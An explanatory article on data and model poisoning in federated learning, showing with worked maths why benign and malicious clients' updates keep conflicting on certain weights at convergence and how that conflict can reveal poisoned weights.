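# Conflicting weight updates in federated learning: why they persist and how they reveal poisoning

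## Federated training and the poisoning problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model locally and sends back the result, and a central server combines the results into a new shared version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had mobile phones in mind, since what people type and photograph is useful for training but much of it is private. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists later uses, including next-word prediction in Google's keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri, and credit rating for small firms at WeBank, a Chinese bank.

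The participants are called clients. A client can be a phone or a whole organisation, and the difference matters for security. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates "cross-device" federations, which may span billions of devices that each take part perhaps once, from "cross-silo" federations, which typically have 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks. In a cross-silo federation, the server can identify each client, and most clients take part in every round.

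Because clients keep their training data private, the server sees only the numbers they send. A malicious client can try to make the shared model misbehave by training on false examples or tampering with its update before sending it, which is called poisoning. The server then combines the attackers' updates with everyone else's, and the two groups may push some of the model's weights in opposite directions.

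### One round of federated averaging

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a list of adjustable numbers. McMahan and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network with about 1.7 million of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels in the training data. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The procedure then moves each weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

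Federated averaging, or FedAvg, puts a shared schedule around this procedure. A round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current weights, the global model, to the clients that take part in the round.
2. Each client starts from those weights and trains on its own data, often for one or a few passes.
3. Each client subtracts the weights it received from the weights it ended with. The difference is its update, which it returns to the server.
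4. The server takes the weighted mean of the updates and adds it to the global model.

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, write the last two steps like this:

$$\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at the start of round $t$, and $S_t$ is the set of clients that take part. For each client $k$, $w_t^k$ is its weights after local training, $\Delta_t^k$ is its update, and $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how much of the mean update the server applies. With $\eta = 1$, the new global model is the weighted mean of the clients' models, which is how McMahan and colleagues first wrote the rule. Some systems have clients send $w_t^k$ instead of $\Delta_t^k$,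 which makes no practical difference because the server has $w_t$ and can subtract it.

Suppose one weight stands at 0.500. Two clients with 100 examples each return changes of +0.04 and 0, and a third client with 200 examples returns −0.01. The mean, weighted by number of examples, is (4 + 0 − 2)/400 = 0.005, so the weight rises to 0.505. The third client's update would have lowered the weight, and that client holds half of the data, but the first client's update is four times as large. An average depends on the size of each update as well as the number of clients behind it.

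The server computes this sum separately for every weight, so it is possible to check which clients pushed a given weight up and which pushed it down. FedAvg is one aggregation rule, the term for a method of combining updates. A server could instead take the median of the updates for each weight, or let the clients vote on the sign of the change.

### IID and non-IID data

How much honest clients agree depends on how similar their data are. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples look like a random draw from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues define the IID case as one where the loss on a client's own examples, averaged over the random draw, equals the loss on all clients' examples together. When this doesn't hold, the data are non-IID, and a client's own loss may be a poor guide to the loss across all clients.

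McMahan and colleagues tested both cases on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, divided them into 200 pieces of 300 images, and gave each client two pieces, so most clients held only two of the ten digits. Training on a client that holds only threes and eights does nothing to preserve the network's ability to recognize sevens. In one configuration, the network needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on the shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data. They considered reaching that accuracy on the sorted data impressive for an average of models trained on different pairs of digits.

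This split was deliberately extreme. Real differences between clients are messier, and Avent and colleagues sort them into several kinds. Clients may hold the same classes in different proportions (kangaroos appear mainly in Australia and in zoos). The same class may look different from one client to another, such as parked cars with and without snow. Clients may also label the same input differently, as when two people would finish a sentence with different words. Avent and colleagues add that the IID assumption almost never holds in practice, though it simplifies the theory and gives a baseline for comparison.

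### Label flipping and backdoors

Here, a benign client is one that follows the protocol and trains on correctly labelled data, while a malicious client tries to plant wrong behaviour in the global model. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, names two forms of poisoning as the most widely discussed.

The simpler attack is label flipping, in which attackers relabel their own examples of a source class as a target class. In an example from Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, a malicious client changes the label on each of its airplane pictures to "bird" and then trains exactly as the protocol prescribes. The attackers hope that the finished model will classify other people's airplanes as birds too. They need no knowledge of the network and no special software.

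Tolpegin and colleagues tested label flipping on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50 clients holding IID data. When 30% of the clients relabelled dogs as cats, the share of dog pictures that the model recognised as dogs fell by about 50 percentage points, to 19.7%. With 10% malicious clients, the drop was about 8 points. With 40%, the model recognised no dogs, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

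A backdoor is harder still to notice, because the wrong behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ozdayi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells cars from planes. The attacker designs a logo, pastes it onto some pictures of blue cars, and labels only those pictures "plane". The trained model may classify ordinary blue cars correctly and still call a blue car with the logo a plane, so tests on pictures without the logo would not reveal the backdoor. The trigger can also be a feature of the scene itself, such as a racing stripe on a car. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) planted backdoors of this kind, which they call semantic backdoors, in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*.

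Both examples so far are data poisoning, in which the attacker falsifies the training examples but leaves the training procedure alone. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the procedure or the resulting weights. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced model poisoning to federated learning, assumed an attacker who could change the learning rate, add terms to the loss that make the update look ordinary, and multiply the update before returning it. Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, while a backdoor can be planted by either method.

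### What the attackers and the server can do

Claims about poisoning make sense only relative to a threat model, which states who can do what. *FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) uses one that is common in this literature. The server is honest and aggregates correctly. It receives every client's update separately but none of the data. Fewer than half of the clients are malicious, so at most 9 out of 20. The malicious clients may work together, know the network's architecture and the training algorithm, and can send any update they like. They have no access to the benign clients' data or updates, and no control over how the server combines what it receives. *FedSurrogate* (2026) makes nearly the same assumptions, including the honest majority.

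The server has to assume that most clients are benign because, without trusted data, it can only compare clients with one another. If most were malicious, the benign ones would look like the outliers. Romandini and colleagues also assume that a separate detection method has already identified the malicious clients. Their procedure is meant to repair the global model after that detection.

Many privacy-minded federations do not fit this description because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that such a server cannot look for odd updates or trace them to a client. Any method that compares clients' updates therefore works only in federations that do not use secure aggregation or that find some way around it. It also suits cross-silo federations better than cross-device ones, where a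 given phone may never participate again.

### A federation of twenty

A concrete case helps with the arithmetic. Take 20 clients, of which 14 are benign and 6 are malicious, and write α for the malicious share, so that α = 6/20 = 0.3. Let all clients hold the same number of examples and take part in every round, and let the server use FedAvg with $\eta = 1$. For any single weight, the change from one round to the next is then

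$$w_{t+1} - w_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_B + \alpha\,\Delta_M = 0.7\,\Delta_B + 0.3\,\Delta_M,$$

where $\Delta_B$ is the average update of the 14 benign clients for that weight and $\Delta_M$ the average update of the 6 malicious ones. If the benign clients raise the weight by 0.01 on average and the malicious clients lower it by 0.01, it rises by 0.004.

Romandini and colleagues tested federations of this size and composition. In their label-flipping experiments, each malicious client falsified only 10% of its labels, partly to escape notice. If all clients have equally large datasets, only 3% of the federation's labels are false. For the backdoor, each malicious client put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 10% of its images. They ran each attack on both IID and non-IID data. They simulated the non-IID data with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw a random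 mix of classes for each client, so one client may have many ships and few frogs while another has the reverse.

Six malicious clients out of 20 were enough for either attack to clearly affect the model trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the poisoned global model's accuracy on ordinary test images and how often models gave the answer the attackers wanted on the malicious data. The last column is for a model that Romandini and colleagues trained from scratch without that data.

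| Attack and data | Accuracy on test images | Attackers' answer, poisoned model | Attackers' answer, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, IID | 80% | 60% | 4% |
| Label flipping, non-IID | 79% | 37% | 11% |
| Backdoor, IID | 75% | 83% | 3% |
| Backdoor, non-IID | 73% | 73% | 2% |

Malicious clients' influence depends on three shares that the single number α does not distinguish: their share of the clients, their share of the training examples (which FedAvg weighs by), and their share of the examples that matter for the attack. These shares can differ widely when data are non-IID. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) reports label-flipping experiments in which malicious clients relabelled circles as donuts. In one run, they made up half of the clients and held 50.1% of the averaging weight, but had only 21.4% of the circle images, and the attack was ineffective. In another, they made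 up 30% of the clients but had 64.3% of the circles, and after 50 rounds the model misclassified 12.6% of clean test circles as donuts. In the federation of twenty, the first two shares are equal by construction, but the third is close to them only if the data are IID.

### The claim about divergent weights

Romandini and colleagues argue that clients' updates show which weights are poisoned. As training proceeds, they reason, benign and malicious clients come to agree on most weights, but the malicious minority keeps disagreeing with the majority on some. This disagreement can persist at convergence, when the global model has stopped changing. They conclude that the weights on which the two groups differ most are the most likely to be poisoned, that is, to carry the behaviour the attackers wanted. Romandini's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Federated Learning Through Distributed Ledger Technology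 Integration* (2025), gives the argument in nearly the same words. The argument has three separate premises, each of which could be true while the next is false: the two groups come to agree on most weights, their disagreement on a few weights lasts, and a large difference on a weight indicates that it is probably poisoned.

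## How the same weight comes to be pushed in opposite directions

Romandini and colleagues call a weight "contested" when benign and malicious clients change it in conflicting ways. In the notation of the federation of twenty, a weight is contested when $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_M$, the two groups' average updates for it, have opposite signs. Individual clients may still differ from their group's average. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that benign and malicious updates conflict on at least some weights. These weights are easiest to identify in the network's last layer, where the labels enter the calculation directly.

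### The error at each output neuron

The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class. Output neuron $i$ takes the features $h_1, h_2, \dots$ that the earlier layers have computed from the input, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called the bias. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} h_j + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}.$$

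The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the label is $c$, then

$$L = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log \sum_k e^{o_k}.$$

To find the gradient, differentiate with respect to one score, $o_i$. The second term contributes exactly $p_i$. The first contributes −1 if $i$ is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. Writing $y_i$ for a number that is 1 at the labelled class and 0 everywhere else gives the error at neuron $i$, and the chain rule then gives the gradient for each weight that feeds the neuron:

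$$\delta_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = (p_i - y_i)\,h_j.$$

The same error is a factor in the gradient of every weight into that neuron. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to explain where a flipped label affects the model. Because every $p_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the error is negative at the labelled class and positive at all the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of whichever class the example is labelled with and lowers the rest.

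### Three classes and one flipped label

Suppose a three-class network receives an image of class 1 and returns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A benign client and an attacker both hold this image and start from the same global model. The benign client labels the image as class 1, and the attacker relabels it as class 2.

| Output neuron | Probability | Benign client's error | Attacker's error | Weights into this neuron |
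|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | contested |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | contested |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | pushed the same way |

If a feature has the value 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the benign client changes the weight from that feature to neuron 1 by −0.1 × (−0.4) × 2 = +0.08 in one step, while the attacker changes it by −0.12. At neuron 2 the changes are −0.06 and +0.14. At neuron 3 both clients lower the weight by 0.02, because neither labels the image as class 3. If all 20 clients of the example federation took this step, the weight into neuron 1 would rise by 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.02, a quarter of the 0.08 it would rise without the attack.

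Subtracting the attacker's errors from the benign client's gives (−1, 1, 0). The probabilities cancel, so for the same image and model, the size of the gap is always 1 at each of the two affected neurons. The probabilities only determine how much of the gap comes from each client. Here the benign client accounts for 0.4 of the gap at neuron 1 and the attacker for 0.6. If the network gave class 1 a probability of 0.95, the shares would be 0.05 and 0.95.

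The feature matters too, since a weight whose feature is zero gets no push from either client. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (2022) points out that common image networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the features entering the last layer are never negative. The sign of the error therefore sets the direction of the push for all the weights into a neuron. If two clients have quite different pictures of the same class and one has flipped the label, they will push the same neuron's weights in opposite directions, except where a feature is zero in one of the pictures.

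This pattern of signs is regular enough to leak private data. *iDLG* (2020) recovers the label of a single training example from its gradient by finding the one output neuron where the gradient is negative. In the example above, a server could use this method to recover "class 1" from the benign client's gradient and "class 2" from the attacker's, but it couldn't tell which label was true.

### From one image to a client's update

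A client trains on many images, and the gradient for a batch is the average over its examples. An attacker's correctly labelled images therefore offset some of the effect of the false ones. Suppose that only images of class 1 activate a certain feature, that the network gives each of them a probability of 0.6 for class 1, and that the attacker relabels a fraction $f$ of them. If the feature is equally strong in all of them, the average error at neuron 1 is

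$$0.6f - 0.4(1-f) = f - 0.4.$$

The attacker's client and benign clients push the weight from this feature to neuron 1 in opposite directions only if the attacker relabels more than 40% of the class. At 30%, the attacker's client still raises the weight, but only a quarter as much as a benign client would. In general, the threshold is $1 - p_1$, so as the network assigns a higher probability to the correct class, a smaller fraction of false labels is enough to reverse the update.

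*Federated Art Chase* measures how much agreement remains in practice. In its experiments on hand-drawn sketches, clients trained only the last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, and the server computed a reference update from 1,000 clean drawings. Cosine similarity to this reference is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for benign clients and 0.16 to 0.29 for malicious ones. Even when every client flipped labels, the average was 0.23, because at least 64% of each client's examples were still correctly labelled. So poisoned updates can agree with clean ones in most respects, even in the layer where the conflict is easiest to see.

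The formula also gives the exact direction only for a client's first step. After that, each client computes its errors from weights it has already changed, and its update is the sum of all its steps. Two clients can start by pushing a weight in opposite directions and finish with changes of the same sign, or the reverse.

### How the conflict reaches earlier layers

Training also changes the layers that compute the features. The gradient of the loss with respect to feature $h_j$ is $\sum_i \delta_i w_{ij}$, the sum of the output neurons' errors, each multiplied by the weight that connects the feature to that neuron. For the flipped image, the benign client's gradient minus the attacker's is $w_{2j} - w_{1j}$, so the two gradients differ only as much as the feature's weights for the two classes differ.

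Suppose class 1 is cats and class 2 is dogs, and a feature that responds to fur has weights of 0.8 towards cat, 0.7 towards dog and −0.5 towards the third class. The gradient for this feature is −0.16 for the benign client and −0.06 for the attacker. Both are negative, so both clients adjust the earlier layers to make the feature stronger, even though they disagree about the label. A feature that distinguishes cats from dogs might instead have weights of 0.8, −0.6 and 0 towards the same three classes. Its gradients are −0.50 for the benign client and +0.90 for the attacker, so the clients push the weights that produce it in opposite directions.

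This suggests that flipping labels between similar classes causes less conflict in the earlier layers than flipping them between dissimilar ones. Romandini and colleagues flipped the labels that an unpoisoned model most often got wrong, and those classes probably share many features.

### One client trained twice

Jebreel and colleagues measured the conflict in a full-sized network. One of 20 clients holding IID data from CIFAR-10 trained ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, on its correct labels. The same client then relabelled its cat images as dogs and trained again. The researchers compared the two gradients by magnitude (vector length) and by the angle between them. An angle of 0° means the same direction, 90° means no overall agreement or opposition, and 180° means exactly opposite directions.

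| Part of the network | Magnitude, correct labels | Magnitude, flipped labels | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Cat and dog neurons | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| The other output neurons | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The two gradients are almost identical over the whole model, but at the cat and dog neurons the angle between them is more than 90°. It is still well short of 180°, probably because the client's pictures of the other eight classes push both neurons down in either run. The gradient at these two neurons is nearly three times as large with flipped labels. This also fits the formula, because a network that already recognises most cats makes small errors on them when measured against correct labels and large errors when measured against flipped ones. At the other eight neurons, where the client's targets are the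 same in both runs, the gradients stay close.

These results come from a single client, and the whole-model row needs some caution. In their defence against the attack, Jebreel and colleagues calculate gradients by dividing the change in the weights by the learning rate. If they did the same in this experiment, where the learning rate was 0.01, the model moved a distance of about 3,500 in one round, or roughly 1 per parameter, which is far more than weights in such a network normally move. The comparison may have included the running averages that ResNet18 stores to normalise its layers, which can be large and aren't trained by gradient descent. In that case, the angle between the trained weights alone could be well above 0.41°. The output-layer rows don't have this problem.

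### Why comparing whole models hides the conflict

Even without that complication, the angle over the whole model would be small. With ten classes, ResNet18's output layer has 5,130 parameters, and 1,026 of them belong to any two given classes. If all 11 million entries in two updates were equally large, and the updates differed only in having opposite signs at the 1,026 parameters of the two neurons that matter, the angle between them would be only about 1.1°.

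Real updates also differ in the other layers, but those differences reveal little about the attack. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) gives two reasons. Early layers usually extract features that all classes share, such as edges, so benign and malicious clients train them for much the same purpose. Most parameters in a deep network are also redundant, so changes to them need not affect what the network does.

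The size of the network seems to affect whether whole updates can separate malicious clients from benign ones. Jebreel and colleagues plotted clients' updates in two dimensions, using principal component analysis to keep the directions in which the updates varied most. For a digit-recognition network with about 22,000 parameters, whole updates separated 30 malicious clients from 70 benign ones. For ResNet18, with 6 malicious clients out of 20, whole updates did not separate the groups, but updates to the output layer did. The two tests also used different images, so size may not be the only cause.

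For this reason, recent defences tend to examine only a small part of each update. *STAR-FL* (2026) uses the final layer, on the grounds that analysing it takes little computation and still captures the essential differences between honest and malicious clients. *FL-OA* (2026) instead scores parameters by importance. In a test with seven benign and three malicious devices on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, similarity over the important parameters separated the two groups better than similarity over all parameters. Part of that improvement may come from the selection itself, since a parameter scores higher when its update is unusually large or departs from the majority.

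### Equal gaps with different causes

A large difference between the groups on a weight doesn't prove the weight is contested. In the table below, the gap between the average benign and the average malicious update is 0.020 in every row. The last column gives the change in the global model when 30% of the clients are malicious.

| What happens to the weight | Benign average | Malicious average | Change in global model |
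|---|---|---|---|
| The groups push in opposite directions | +0.010 | −0.010 | +0.004 |
| Both raise it, malicious clients by more | +0.010 | +0.030 | +0.016 |
| Only malicious clients move it | 0 | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| Only benign clients move it | +0.020 | 0 | +0.014 |

Only the first weight is contested. The second could come from ordinary differences in data or from attackers who multiply their updates. The third is in some ways the most worrying, because the malicious minority alone determines the direction. It can arise when a feature, such as a backdoor trigger, is zero on all benign images and active only on the attackers' images, so benign clients have no gradient to oppose the change. The fourth can arise when the malicious clients have no examples that activate the feature.

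Romandini and colleagues consider only agreement and conflict between the groups. Their method ranks weights by the squared difference between the groups' averages, which would be the same for all four rows of the table. It therefore detects disagreement even when the groups aren't pushing a weight in opposite directions.

### Overlapping influence on a layer

A list of the weights that malicious clients changed cannot replace a comparison of directions, because benign clients have probably changed those weights too. Romandini and colleagues trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, on CIFAR-10 for one round and measured the percentage of weights in one deep convolutional layer that each client had influenced. The sets of weights overlapped heavily from client to client.

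Such overlap is expected from the output-layer formula. Predicted probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1, so every training example produces some error at every output neuron, including those for classes the client has never seen. Each example therefore moves every last-layer weight whose feature is active. In the earlier layers, many different images activate the same features, so clients with different data train the same weights.

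Benign and malicious clients differ in how they change the weights they share. In a test with 14 benign and 6 malicious clients, Romandini and colleagues averaged each group's models after one round and found that most weights differed very little, while a few differed much more. The skewness of these differences, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few large values lengthen its right tail, was 158 for IID data and 96 for non-IID data. In the non-IID case, differences among the benign clients' own data made the gaps between the groups more pronounced.

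These results fit the premise that the two groups agree on most weights, but one round isn't enough to establish it. Both groups had just started from the same global model, so a small gap in a weight may only mean that neither group had changed it much.

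## Why the disagreement remains at convergence

A gap between benign and malicious clients' updates after one round could close later. If the two groups differed only because both were still learning, more training would bring their updates together, and a server that compared them late in training would find no difference. Whether that happens depends on what it means for a federation to have converged.

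### Two meanings of convergence

The server updates the global model by adding the average of the clients' updates. Here, convergence means only that this average is close to zero. The model may already minimise every client's loss, so that every update is zero, or the clients may still be sending nonzero updates that cancel when the server averages them.

Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, built a method on this distinction. They consider two groups of clients with data from different sources. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the groups' shares of the average, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ their losses, then at a point where the global model stops,

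$$a_1 \nabla R_1 + a_2 \nabla R_2 = 0.$$

At convergence, the two groups' gradients are either both zero or point in exactly opposite directions, with the smaller group having the larger gradient. Sattler and colleagues call the groups congruent if one model can minimise both losses, and incongruent otherwise. They list adversaries who alter their own data as a special case of incongruence. Their server classifies the clients as incongruent if the average update is near zero in length while the longest single client's update is still long.

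### The balance on one weight

The same cancellation is easy to follow on a single weight. Suppose the benign clients' loss is lowest when the weight equals $b$, the malicious clients' loss is lowest at $m$, and both losses are parabolas:

$$L_B(w) = \tfrac{h}{2}(w-b)^2, \qquad L_M(w) = \tfrac{h}{2}(w-m)^2.$$

The constant $h$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient grows as the weight moves away from its best value. It sets how hard a client pulls the weight back. Let each client take one gradient step per round. From here on, $\eta$ is the clients' learning rate, and the server's stays at 1. The two groups' updates are

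$$\Delta_B = \eta h (b-w), \qquad \Delta_M = \eta h (m-w).$$

The weight stops moving when $(1-\alpha)\Delta_B + \alpha\Delta_M = 0$. The factor $\eta h$ drops out of this equation, which leaves

$$w^* = (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha\, m.$$

Putting $w^*$ back into the updates gives

$$\Delta_B = \eta h\,\alpha\,(b-m), \qquad \Delta_M = \eta h\,(1-\alpha)(m-b), \qquad \Delta_M - \Delta_B = \eta h\,(m-b).$$

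In the federation of twenty, α is 0.3. In this example, $b = 1$, $m = -1$ and $\eta h = 0.1$, and the weight starts at −3, outside the range where the groups disagree.

| Rounds completed | Weight | Next benign update | Next malicious update | Next combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | +0.400 | +0.200 | +0.340 |
| 10 | −0.79 | +0.179 | −0.021 | +0.119 |
| 30 | +0.26 | +0.074 | −0.126 | +0.014 |
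| Limit | +0.40 | +0.060 | −0.140 | 0 |

The weight settles at 0.4. Each round, every one of the 14 benign clients still tries to raise it by 0.06, and every one of the 6 malicious clients still tries to lower it by 0.14. The benign clients make up 0.7 of the total and the malicious clients 0.3, so the updates cancel when averaged (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14).

Training removes the part of the updates that the two groups have in common, but the gap between the updates is 0.2 in every row, so the disagreement on this weight doesn't grow. At the start both groups raise the weight. It becomes contested only after nine rounds, when it passes −1, so a server that looked for opposite signs in the first few rounds would miss it.

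The smaller group also makes the larger updates. With 6 attackers among 20 clients, a malicious update at convergence is 14/6, or about 2.3, times as large as a benign one. A single attacker would send an update 19 times as large, while nine attackers would send updates only 1.2 times as large. This ratio depends only on the sizes of the two groups, so the same would hold for a minority of benign clients with unusual data.

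### What flipped labels leave behind

The loss of a real classifier isn't a parabola, but flipped labels lead to the same kind of balance. Suppose all clients hold images of class 1 that the network cannot tell apart, and every malicious client relabels its copies as class 2. A share α of the labels is then false. If the network gives class 1 the probability $p$ and class 2 the rest, the average cross-entropy loss over all clients is

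$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha \log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p = 1-\alpha$. The network's best output is therefore the proportions of the labels, which are 70% for class 1 and 30% for class 2 when α is 0.3.

That answer leaves both groups with an error. The error at an output neuron is the predicted probability minus the label's value, so at neuron 1 it is $-\alpha$ (−0.3) for a benign client and $1-\alpha$ (+0.7) for a malicious one. At neuron 2 the signs are reversed. The errors cancel in the average, but they still differ by exactly 1, as they did for a single image before training.

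At convergence, even attackers who flip only a few of their labels push against the benign clients, although weakly. As shown earlier, they do so only if the fraction of the class they relabel exceeds one minus the predicted probability. If malicious clients relabel a fraction $f$ of the class, the share of false labels across the whole federation is $\alpha f$, and at the optimum the threshold is also $\alpha f$. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, $f$ always exceeds it. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and the attackers relabel 10% of class 1, the network predicts class 1 with probability 0.97, and the average error at neuron 1 is −0.03 for benign clients and +0.07 for malicious ones.

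### The two patterns at convergence

Romandini and colleagues sort the weights of a converged model into two types. For some weights, the current value works well for both groups, so both updates are nearly zero. They suggest that these weights usually hold knowledge common to all clients, including malicious ones. The other weights are contested, and each group changes them to reduce the loss on its own data, which produces conflicting updates.

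The balance supports this division, and it even removes an ambiguity. Early in training, a large gap need not mean that the groups are pushing in opposite directions. At convergence it must, because otherwise the combined update would not be zero. On each weight, the group averages must either both vanish or have opposite signs. (A weight that only attackers push keeps moving until they stop pushing it, and then shows no gap. Backdoors can exploit this.)

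In the proof that their method removes malicious influence, Romandini and colleagues describe benign updates at convergence as "small and mutually consistent". The word "small" could mislead readers, because benign updates to a contested weight can't all be near zero when they have to cancel the malicious ones. With 6 attackers among 20 clients, the average benign update is 43% as large as the average malicious one, and with 9 attackers it is 82% as large. A server therefore can't detect poisoning at convergence by looking for weights where only the malicious updates are far from zero.

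They also attribute the persistence of the disagreement to malicious clients typically being a minority. But in the one-weight balance, the gap is $\eta h(m-b)$ whatever α is. The disagreement persists because the two groups' updates pull the weight toward different values, and it would persist even if the groups were equal in size. Their relative sizes determine where the weight settles, and so which group's preferred value it is closer to.

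### Evidence from longer training

Romandini and colleagues plotted the divergence after one round, but Jebreel and colleagues followed the gradients for much longer. They trained a small digit network for 200 rounds on IID data from 100 clients, and ResNet18 for 100 rounds on mildly non-IID CIFAR-10 data from 20 clients. In each federation, 10% or 30% of the clients flipped labels from 7 to 1 or from dog to cat. Every client passed over its data three times per round.

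They reasoned that all clients share the same aim at the output neurons of untargeted classes, so errors there should shrink as the model learns, while errors at the source and target neurons should stay large. This is what they found. The share of attackers and the distribution of the data affected the sizes of the gradients, but the gradients at the source and target neurons remained larger than the others throughout training in every case they plotted.

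This is good evidence for persistence in the output layer, but the plots include no attack-free run for comparison. Networks commonly confuse cats with dogs, so those two neurons might have had the largest gradients anyway, although this explanation is less convincing for 7 and 1. The size of a gradient also doesn't indicate its direction, so the plots alone cannot show that the two groups were still pulling in opposite directions.

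Sattler and colleagues ran a longer test in which two clients trained a network on MNIST for 1,000 rounds. In one version, both clients held random samples of all digits, but with labels swapped so that they contradicted each other. In the control, one client held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9, all correctly labelled. The average update went to zero in both versions. The larger of the two clients' updates also shrank in the control, but with contradictory labels it levelled off and even grew.

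The control is the more informative half of the experiment because it shows that different data alone need not produce a lasting conflict. Its two clients had no digit in common, which is about as non-IID as clients can be, yet their updates faded because one network can recognise all ten digits. However, the experiment had two equal clients rather than a malicious minority, and it measured whole updates rather than individual weights.

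In a second experiment, Sattler and colleagues divided 20 clients into four groups, each with a different pair of swapped labels, and compared the directions of the clients' updates after each of the first 50 rounds. The groups became steadily easier to separate, and about 10 rounds were enough to split them correctly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This may be because, as in the one-weight balance, the shared part of the updates shrinks and the conflict makes up more of what is left.

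### Learning-rate decay and sampling noise

Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, and since every update is proportional to $\eta$, all updates shrink with it. If $\eta$ fell to a tenth in the example, the weight would still settle at 0.4, but the updates would be +0.006 and −0.014. The gap would shrink from 0.2 to 0.02 even though each group's local optimum stayed the same. Dividing the updates by the learning rate, as Jebreel and colleagues do in their defence, makes gaps from different rounds comparable again. With plain gradient descent, ranking weights within one round doesn't require this division, because the same factor multiplies every gap.

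A low learning rate can also make a model look converged when it isn't. If $\eta$ falls too quickly, the combined update becomes tiny before the groups' pushes cancel, and a weight may stop well short of its balance point. A server that compares the length of updates with a fixed threshold, as in Sattler and colleagues' criterion, would have to adjust the threshold as the rate falls.

Sampling noise causes a different difficulty. Clients compute gradients on small random batches, which makes each update partly random. In *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied federated averaging with a constant learning rate and strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere and have a single minimum. They prove that with exact gradients and a small enough rate, the global model converges to one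 point. With random batches, it settles into a stationary distribution, so the model keeps moving but the probability distribution of its position no longer changes.

Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Federated Optimization Fails to Achieve Perfect Fitting?*, also describe a model that keeps moving within a region late in training unless the local learning rate decays to zero, but they attribute this to the distance between clients' optima. Under Mangold and colleagues' assumptions, that distance isn't enough to keep the model moving, since the model in the one-weight example settles smoothly even though its clients' optima are far apart.

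Averaging over rounds reduces the noise. Suppose each client's update for the weight varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4, independently of the others. The difference between the averages of 14 benign and 6 malicious clients then has a standard deviation of about 0.195, which is about as large as the true gap of 0.2, so the server can learn little from one round. Over 25 rounds, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to 0.04. Changes in the global weight between rounds don't affect the gap, because with equal curvature they shift both groups' updates by the same amount. Romandini and colleagues use only the last round before the repair, which saves storage but gives up this averaging.

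### Several local steps

So far each client has taken one step per round, whereas real clients take many. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) describes the result as client drift: all clients start from the same model, but each moves towards the optimum for its own data. For the parabolas above, a client that takes $K$ steps covers a fraction

$$c = 1-(1-\eta h)^K$$

of the distance to its optimum. This fraction simply replaces $\eta h$ in the earlier formulas. With five steps it is 0.41, so the updates at convergence are +0.25 and −0.57 and the gap is 0.82. With very many steps, every client arrives at its own optimum, and the gap approaches the full distance of 2. The balance point stays at 0.4 throughout. Local training therefore makes the disagreement easier to see.

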